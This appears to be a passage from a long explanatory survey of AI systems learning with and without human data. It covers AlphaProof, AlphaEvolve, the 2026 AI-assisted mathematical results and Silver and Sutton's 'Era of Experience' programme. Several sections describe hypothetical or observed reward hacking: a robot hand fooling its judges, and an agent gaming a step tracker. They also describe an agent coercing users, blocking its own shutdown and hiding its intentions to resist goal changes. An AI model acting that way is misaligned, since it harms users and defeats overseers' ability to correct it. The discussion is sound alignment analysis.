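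AlphaTensor rediscovered from scratch Strassen's method and a 23-multiplication method for 3 × 3 matrices, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). By combining small methods, it also improved the records for more than 70 larger matrix sizes. DeepMind trained it for a week on 64 TPUs.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry (2024) also learned from examples that a computer had generated by working backwards. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules of geometry to draw conclusions from a diagram, but many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention, so a neural network suggests extra points. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, one can add the midpoint of the third side and compare the two halves.

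To train the network, DeepMind generated random diagrams by computer, used the engine to derive everything it could from them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that did not appear in the theorem, the network could learn from it which extra points are useful. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. Trinh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the program solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compared with an average of 25.9 for gold medallists. The network learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, but the proofs it imitated were computer-generated.

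AlphaProof covers more of mathematics and relies much more on people. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature*. DeepMind trained it in stages:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean.
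3. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about one million problems written by people into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them with a tree search, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

Many translations did not match the original problem, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because Lean can check a proof of any statement it receives. For the hardest test problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before returning to the original.

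AlphaProof's training resembles that of the first AlphaGo more than that of AlphaZero, although it is often described as AlphaZero's successor. Like the first AlphaGo, it imitated people before learning by trial and error. A program learning Go can play against itself to get opponents at its own level, but a theorem prover has no opponent and needs a supply of problems that are neither trivial nor impossible. People supplied those problems for AlphaProof.

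Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

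| System | Learned without people | Supplied by people | Started from human text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | which moves clear the table | the game, the allowed numbers, known symmetries | no |
| AlphaGeometry | which points to add | the deduction rules, the way of drawing random diagrams | no |
| AlphaProof | how to prove or disprove formal statements | text and code, example proofs, about one million problems | yes |
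| AlphaEvolve | which changes improve a program | the text its language models learned from, a starting program, a way to score results | yes |

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with and without human text

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to suggest changes to a program, then runs and scores the changed versions. It repeats the process starting from the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

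AlphaEvolve also worked on 4 × 4 matrices, so it can be compared with AlphaTensor on almost the same task.

| Method | Multiplications | Numbers it works for |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | all |
| Strassen's method, used twice (1969) | 49 | all |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | complex numbers |
| Later versions by other researchers (2025–2026) | 48 | any system in which 2 has an inverse |

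Arithmetic modulo 2 uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor's 47-step method relies on terms that cancel under this rule, so it fails for ordinary numbers, for which AlphaTensor found nothing better than 49 steps. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version that doesn't need complex numbers. This version still divides by 2, which is impossible modulo 2 because 2 equals 0. Neither record beats the other, because they apply to different number systems.

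"Non-commutative" in the title means that the method works even when ab and ba are different. People had known since 1970 how to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 46 multiplications, but only if ab = ba. That condition fails when a and b are blocks of a larger matrix, which is where such methods are useful. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, while the usual method uses 64 multiplications and 48 other operations. The extra additions are worthwhile only for large matrices, because multiplying two large blocks takes much more work than adding them. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks six times, so using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each step reduces the total number of multiplications from 49⁶ to 48⁶, or by about 12%.

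AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that people had missed for 56 years, even though its language models had learned from human text. This does not show that the text gave it an advantage over AlphaTensor, because DeepMind had limited AlphaTensor's moves for ordinary arithmetic to whole numbers from −2 to 2. AlphaEvolve's method uses halves and imaginary numbers, so AlphaTensor could not have represented it in that form. The limit made the search manageable, but it ruled out a right solution along with many wrong ones, so it fails the test that a reader of Brooks's post suggested. The language models improved a program that searched for the 48 products by numerical optimisation, rather than choosing the products directly.

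### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows, and most mathematicians who worked on the problem agreed.

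In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. OpenAI (2026) described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not built for mathematics and had no special procedure for searching for proofs. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result, and the paper lists no human authors. Outside mathematicians also checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

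The proof starts from the idea behind Erdős's arrangement. Write each grid point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers. The squared distance of a + bi from the origin is

a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi)

The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor of each and multiplying gives, for example,

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

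Both points are √65 from the origin, since 4² + 7² and 8² + 1² both equal 65. The other choices of factors, and quarter turns of all these points, bring the total to 16. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of √65, every point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at a distance of exactly 1. Each further prime that is one more than a multiple of four adds another choice of factor, which doubles the number of neighbours.

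| Primes used | Product | Neighbours at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 16 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 32 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 32,045 | 64 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 | 1,185,665 | 128 |

The grid needs at least about as many points as the product of the primes, or most of the neighbours would lie outside it. Each new prime multiplies the number of points needed by a larger factor than the last, but only doubles the number of neighbours. This is why Erdős's exponent falls towards 1.

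The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, called number fields, that have richer symmetries. Among the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into one pair of factors and so offers one choice. In a suitable number field of degree 2d, a single prime can split into d pairs and offer d choices. The construction can therefore reuse a few small primes and increase d instead of adding ever larger primes. In outline, the number of neighbours then grows like aᵈ and the number of points n like bᵈ, for some fixed a and b, so

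number of neighbours ≈ aᵈ = n^δ, where δ = log a / log b

This exponent does not shrink as n grows. The hard part is finding fields of ever higher degree in which the same primes keep splitting and other quantities do not grow too fast. The model used Golod–Shafarevich theory, which dates from the 1960s, to show that infinite towers of such fields exist.

The result is at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. The best proven upper limit is still about n^(4/3), so the true exponent could be anywhere between 1.014 and 1.333. By a rough calculation, Sawin's bound overtakes Erdős's only when n has more than a billion trillion digits, so trying small arrangements on a computer would have given no hint of the improvement.

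Algebraic number theorists already knew these tools, but nobody had expected them to matter for this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Several experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer, because it would probably have needed new ideas. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought part of the model's advantage was that it can work through difficult material for longer than a mathematician without being overwhelmed.

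### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous result came in July 2026 and is much easier to check. Suppose a map takes points (x, y, z) to other points by polynomial formulas. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or flips space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points very close together always go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture said that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed by polynomial formulas, so no two points anywhere go to the same place. Baez (2026) gives the counterexample, a map with three components:

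- z(xy + 1)³ + y²(xy + 1)(3xy + 4)
- y + 3xz(xy + 1)² + 3xy²(3xy + 4)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the third component is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The conjecture is therefore false for three variables. It is also false for any larger number, because the map can leave the extra variables unchanged.

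Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the map using Fable 5, a large language model, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed that the map is a counterexample, using the proof checker Isabelle. The paper notes that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the map is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

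### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of reading a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, tried to settle the hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related question. Anthropic reported that the model, drawing on decades of work by mathematicians, raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

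On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof of the original hypothesis as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard Lean version of the hypothesis. Several separately written proof checkers had also accepted it, including two that are formally proved never to accept a false proof.

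No one had read the whole argument when the communities certified it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) noted that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that a first analysis suggested the argument used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with other fields. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it.

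A training process or journal that relied only on human readers could not have told this proof from a wrong one of the same length within a day. On the day it was posted, Ravi Vakil of Stanford also released a 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which another mathematician had been reading for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models identified problems in the draft within about eight hours. This shows that people with AI tools can judge more than people can alone, but it doesn't refute the human-judge claim, which is about systems rewarded for human approval.

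Lean checks a theorem but not the written explanation that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported a dispute over the proof's origins, in which OpenAI denied all allegations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match its written one, as Torres recounts. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI heavily, produced a proof for the harder case in which no outside force acts on the fluid, along with a Lean version.

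The Riemann proof is less clear evidence of what AI can do alone than the unit distance proof, because an expert guided Claude through months of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he started with an easier setting, then led Claude to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

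### The invariant subspace problem

The model contributed more to a result that Anthropic released on 2 December 2026. The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which generalise rotating, stretching and projecting. In finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles are still defined. They wanted to know whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

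The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Anthropic credits an internal Claude research model with the counterexample, and says its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three kernels, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined.

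In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. AI has also done more than find counterexamples. Three of the results described above are counterexamples, but the Riemann proof shows that a conjecture is true, and Claude's earlier result was a bound on the zeros.

### What the results imply about human data

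The 2026 results came from language models, which start by learning from human text, so starting from human text does not limit a system to human knowledge. The unit distance proof alone shows this. OpenAI tried its model on many problems and did not say in its announcement how many it failed to solve, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible.

The unit distance proof used tools that had existed for decades, and the model's contribution was to identify where they applied and carry the argument through. One could object that the models only recombined human ideas, but mathematicians make many of their own discoveries this way. If reliance on human ideas does limit AI, the limit is much weaker than the objection implies, because it still allows a system to answer questions that people had failed to answer for 80 years.

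Human beliefs did not confine the models to familiar answers either. Most of what people had written about the unit distance problem suggested that Erdős was right, but the model still found a disproof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a move by AlphaGo that surprised commentators in its second game against Lee Sedol. That version of AlphaGo had also started from human data. It estimated that a person would choose the move about once in 10,000 games, but its search led it to play the move anyway.

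There are signs that human text can limit what a model tries. Anthropic suggested that training had made Claude sceptical about its chances on famous open problems. People have good reason to write that such problems are out of reach, and a model that learned this attitude might give up too early. If so, prompting the model to make a serious attempt may partly undo the effect, much as encouragement seemed to help AlphaEvolve.

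None of these results shows that a model trained only to predict human text could have solved the problems. OpenAI did not describe its model's training in the announcement, but companies generally make reasoning models the way DeepSeek made R1, by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining. Many of the results also relied on long computation or repeated checking.

These results also don't settle the human-start claim. To test it on open problems, researchers would need a theorem prover that learned without human text and had similar computing power. AlphaTensor and AlphaGeometry come closest, but each works in a narrow area where a computer can generate useful examples. A general system would also have to decide which of infinitely many true statements were worth proving. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess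 and Go have been. Those games have a fixed aim, but in mathematics, people chose all the problems that made these results famous.

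## The attempt to build general AI without human data

The language models behind the 2026 mathematics results had all learned from human text before they learned by trial and error. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", expect experience to become far more important than text. They argued this in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Each has since started a company based on this view.

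### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton argued that human data is close to its limit in mathematics, coding and science. They said that developers had already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon would, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing. They added that existing data can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a new theorem may follow from old ones, as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture did. But their claim was about imitation "in isolation", and the model that found the disproof had probably also been trained with reinforcement learning.

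In the essay, Silver and Sutton do not ask developers to give up human data. One of their main examples, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. They also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience," a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes agents that keep learning over long periods instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health agent might follow someone's sleep and activity for months, and a science agent might run experiments in a laboratory. The agents' rewards would come from measured results. They could also learn to reason in forms other than human language.

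Silver and Sutton support this with an example from history. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. This is a good argument for experiments, but not for starting without human knowledge, since the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had learned it first.

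In their essay, Silver and Sutton also explain why reinforcement learning lost ground to language models after its successes in games. Game programs had simulators and exact rewards, and their methods did not carry over to open-ended real-world problems. Silver and Sutton think agents can now learn to handle such problems because they can use computers and other tools, and because many real-world measurements, such as costs, exam results and energy use, can serve as rewards.

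A user would choose the goal, and a neural network would turn it into a reward. In simplified form, the reward might be

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a measurement and each w is its weight. For "improve my fitness", the measurements might be resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to increase r, while the system adjusts the weights according to how satisfied the user is. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

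### Judging an idea before anyone tries it

The essay's version of the human-judge claim depends on when people judge. An expert who scores a proposed treatment before any patient receives it is predicting the result rather than measuring it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and say that it usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

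Suppose an agent proposes three recipes for a metal alloy, and experts rate them before anyone makes them.

| Recipe | Average expert rating (out of 10) | Strength when made (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 500 |
| B | 6 | 480 |
| C | 2 | 650 |

An agent learns to propose recipe A if it is rewarded for high ratings, but recipe C if it is rewarded for measured strength. Asking more experts corrects random errors in the ratings but not a prejudice that the experts share. The mistake can also last indefinitely, because nobody finds out that the rating was wrong unless someone makes recipe C.

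People can still provide the reward under this proposal by reporting consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. Silver and Sutton would also let users report how tired they feel after exercise or how bad a headache is.

An AI can go further when people judge its results instead of its proposals, but their judgement still limits it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people make about 900 comparisons between short video clips of its attempts. The judges could recognise a good backflip, though it would have been hard to write a formula for one. In a related experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the judges as if it had succeeded.

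The essay gives arguments for the human-judge claim but no experiment that tests it. Researchers could run a simple test in Go by training one copy of a program on amateurs' ratings of moves and another on the results of games, then having the two play each other. The copy trained on results would play far better than the amateurs. If the copy trained on ratings played as well, that would be evidence against the claim.

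### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) describes its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia Capital co-led the investment, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pretraining and will not imitate anyone. They expect the agent to learn everything from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs by acting in a world built to teach it. *The Superlearner*, from another investor, Index Ventures, says the agent could rediscover language and mathematics and then surpass them. This extends the human-start claim from a single game to general intelligence.

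Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence, writing that removing human pretraining raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games, had already made most of that gain.

The company was founded in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver became a director in January 2026, as he was leaving DeepMind. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. In June it chose Google Cloud to provide computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

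*The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Ineffable Intelligence still had no product in September. Its investors' launch posts describe what the superlearner might do but report no experiments with it.

That month, six recruits received the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how hard it can be to start without human data.

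### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. They want agents that never stop learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes their "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance.

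Sutton and Javed also think the world is far more complex than any simulator, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If they are right, this is a problem for Ineffable as well as for language models. Constantin reports that Silver plans to train agents inside simulated worlds, and an agent could master such a world and still be unprepared for whatever its designers left out.

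Oak Lab has published a first research result, on how a network can ignore noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the method, NetworkIDBD, which extends an algorithm that Sutton developed in 1992. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight after an error e. In the simplest case, a prediction that adds up weighted inputs, the change is

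wᵢ ← wᵢ + α e xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input and α is the step size, which is the same for every weight. Sutton's original algorithm, IDBD, gives each weight its own step size αᵢ and keeps a fading record hᵢ of that weight's recent changes. It then adjusts the step size by

log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + θ e xᵢ hᵢ

where θ is a small constant. If the latest correction is in the same direction as recent ones, the weight has probably been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If the corrections keep reversing, the weight is probably following noise and its step size shrinks.

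Suppose a program has 100 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and only one of them helps predict the answer. The answer also contains unpredictable noise. If every weight has a step size of 0.01, the constant small changes to the weights add as much squared error as the noise. If the weights for the 99 useless inputs had a step size of zero, the added error would be only 0.5% of the noise. SGD could reduce the added error to the same level by lowering every step size to 0.0001, but it would then take about 100 times as long to adapt when the useful input's effect changed.

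In Sutton and Javed's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern while noise overwhelmed SGD. The result concerns one part of a learning algorithm, but the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

Sutton outlined a full design for such an agent in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. The agent would invent features that describe its situation, set itself subtasks based on them, learn skills for those subtasks, predict what each skill does, and use the predictions to plan. Sutton estimated that some of these steps were essentially done, but that others depended on reliable methods for continual deep learning, and that for at least one there were many ideas but no specific proposal.

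Ordinary networks struggle with continual learning. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Sutton now says that the same ideas make catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, "totally curable". This is still a prediction, because the 2024 experiments mainly studied the loss of the ability to learn new skills.

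### A learning rule discovered by machine

Even a program that learns without human data usually follows a learning rule that people wrote, as TD-Gammon did. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar, Silver and others at Google DeepMind tested whether a machine could find a better rule. Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, according to Kahn.

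The researchers trained many agents in different games. Each agent's network produced a policy along with several extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. A second network, the meta-network, worked as follows:

1. It looked at a stretch of an agent's play, including the rewards and the agent's own outputs.
2. It set targets for the agent's policy and predictions, and the agent's network moved towards them.
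3. The agent played on with its changed network, and training adjusted the meta-network to produce targets that led to higher rewards.

The meta-network thus became the learning rule. It could decide what the agents should predict and how those predictions should influence their play.

A rule discovered on 57 Atari games scored higher on those games than existing rules, including MuZero's. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered on 103 games and other tasks, generalised better than the first. These results support the built-in-knowledge claim for learning rules, because a general method with enough computation and varied experience found rules that outperformed those experts had refined for decades.

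The experiment still depended on people. The researchers designed both networks, decided that learning would work through targets, and fixed the meaning of one prediction, the expected reward for each action. People had also made the games and their scoring, so the experiment does not show how to learn where nobody has supplied a score.

### Karpathy's reply to Sutton

In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that because they have no goal in the world, they have no measure of whether they have acted well. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports a similar argument from 2026, that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. This is a fair description of pretraining alone, but a reasoning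 model trained by reinforcement learning also learns from whether its answers were right, and an outside checker such as Lean can check its proofs.

Patel asked why pretraining couldn't be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge does not have to be harmful, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to that approach and methods that scale better overtake them. This differs from the usual argument against starting from human knowledge, which is that copied habits narrow what a system explores. If Sutton is right, the problem is researchers' attachment to the approach, and a team without that attachment could use human data safely.

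Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied on X a few days later, pointing out that animals do not start from nothing. Evolution has prepared a newborn zebra's brain so that it can run within minutes, which it could never do if it had to begin with random muscle movements. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a useful start before it learns by trial and error. He thought AlphaZero's success from scratch was weak evidence about the real world, because Go is so simple and closed by comparison.

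The analogy between pretraining and evolution has a weakness, because the genome is too small to store knowledge the way pretraining does. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. The base model for R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, or roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Evolution mostly supplies the brain's basic wiring, drives and way of learning, which is closer to what Sutton wants to build. But nobody knows how to specify these, and they took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

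Karpathy partly agreed. In his own interview with Patel that October, he said that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He thought the knowledge might be holding models back, and he wanted to find ways to remove much of it while keeping the abilities. So he and Sutton both see drawbacks in human data, but Karpathy thinks it is worth using at the start. DeepMind has not settled on one route. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for its DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) lists four paths to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new paradigms, better coordination between agents, and self-improvement.

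### Trial and error outside a simulator

Games gave AlphaGo Zero and MuZero millions of quick, harmless attempts. Most work offers nothing similar. Suppose a health agent wants to know whether a new exercise programme lowers people's resting heart rate by half a beat per minute more than its current one. If individual results vary by about 8 beats (one standard deviation), a common rule for sample sizes gives

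16 × (8 / 0.5)² ≈ 4,100 people for each programme

If the effect takes three months to appear, a service with a million users could compare only about 120 pairs of programmes in that time.

Some attempts also do harm. A losing move in Go harms no one, but a bad exercise programme may injure someone. An agent that starts with medical knowledge can rule out most dangerous programmes without trying them, but one that starts with none would have to discover the dangers itself. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experiments take time, but count this as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI's self-improvement.

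Simulated worlds avoid the delay and the harm, but somebody has to build them. Designers can write down the physics of a falling object, but an office, a classroom or a court also contains people, and designers need a source for a realistic model of how people behave. The driving experiments described earlier had this problem even with road users, whose behaviour varies much less. If Ineffable's worlds include lifelike people, their behaviour will probably come from human data or designers' knowledge.

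Agents that invented their own language would have no reason to invent English, as Bakhtin and colleagues noted about Diplomacy. They could learn English later by talking to people, but those conversations would also give them human knowledge, and possibly human mistakes. An agent without human data could still make discoveries in mathematics or physics, but people would need some way to understand those discoveries.

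### Byrnes's objection and the replies to it

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make this kind of AI safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mainly through reinforcement learning. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he objects that they do not say which reward would produce an agent that treats people well.

In the fitness example, an agent rewarded for the steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach it to a paint shaker. A powerful agent could also force the user to exercise and prevent them from turning the agent off. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied. Adjusting the weights in the reward does not help if every combination of weights has a dangerous solution.

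Byrnes also thinks agents may learn goals different from their reward. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, even though the drugs would give their brains a strong reward. An agent might likewise try to stop its programmers from changing its current goals.

Byrnes's objection concerns human data, which he thinks makes today's language models safer. A pretrained model imitates human writing, so it picks up much of people's ordinary kindness and respect for rules. An agent that learns only from rewards would see that people help one another, but would have no reason to do the same unless helping served its own goals. The self-play driving policy showed a mild version of this problem by hurrying until it was given some human data.

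Silver had already addressed this kind of worry on a DeepMind podcast. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before that happened. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained. The essay makes a similar argument, with the caveat that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

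Another reply, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, is that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before AI can become extremely capable. Companies have a strong reason to fix agents that cheat, because such agents are less useful. Byrnes agrees that this will work for some time, since developers can turn off an agent that misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee being corrected and hide its intentions. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language, which makes it harder to say what they want.

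Sutton has questioned why people assume that AIs that do not yet exist will be a threat. Byrnes answers that the "Era of Experience" essay makes detailed predictions about future AIs. His own prediction, that such agents would almost certainly not care whether people live or die, is also far from proven. But he is right on the narrower point that the essay, though it lists many things an agent could measure and describes a way to combine them, gives no specific reward along with reasons to expect that an agent trained on it would care about people.

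Researchers also disagree about whether people should judge an agent's actions in advance. Silver and Sutton want to get rid of this prejudgement because, they argue, it stops an agent from finding good strategies that people don't understand. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied a safety method called MONA that relies on it. Under MONA, an agent does not learn from the long-term results of its actions, and an overseer instead judges in advance whether each step looks useful. MONA's designers use this prejudgement because it also stops the agent from finding harmful strategies that people don't understand.

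### Who gains from each view

Ineffable raised its money on the claim that human data limits AI, so its founders and investors gain if people believe it. According to Tech.eu, Silver has promised to give away everything he earns from his shares, which weakens his financial motive but not his investors'. Google and Nvidia have invested in Ineffable and also supply its computing or chips, so they earn money from its experiments, including failed ones.

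Companies that sell human data, by contrast, depend on AI developers continuing to need people's knowledge and judgment. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in June 2025. That October, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade examples for AI. Both companies have also begun to sell simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, for which experts design the problems and decide how to score the results.
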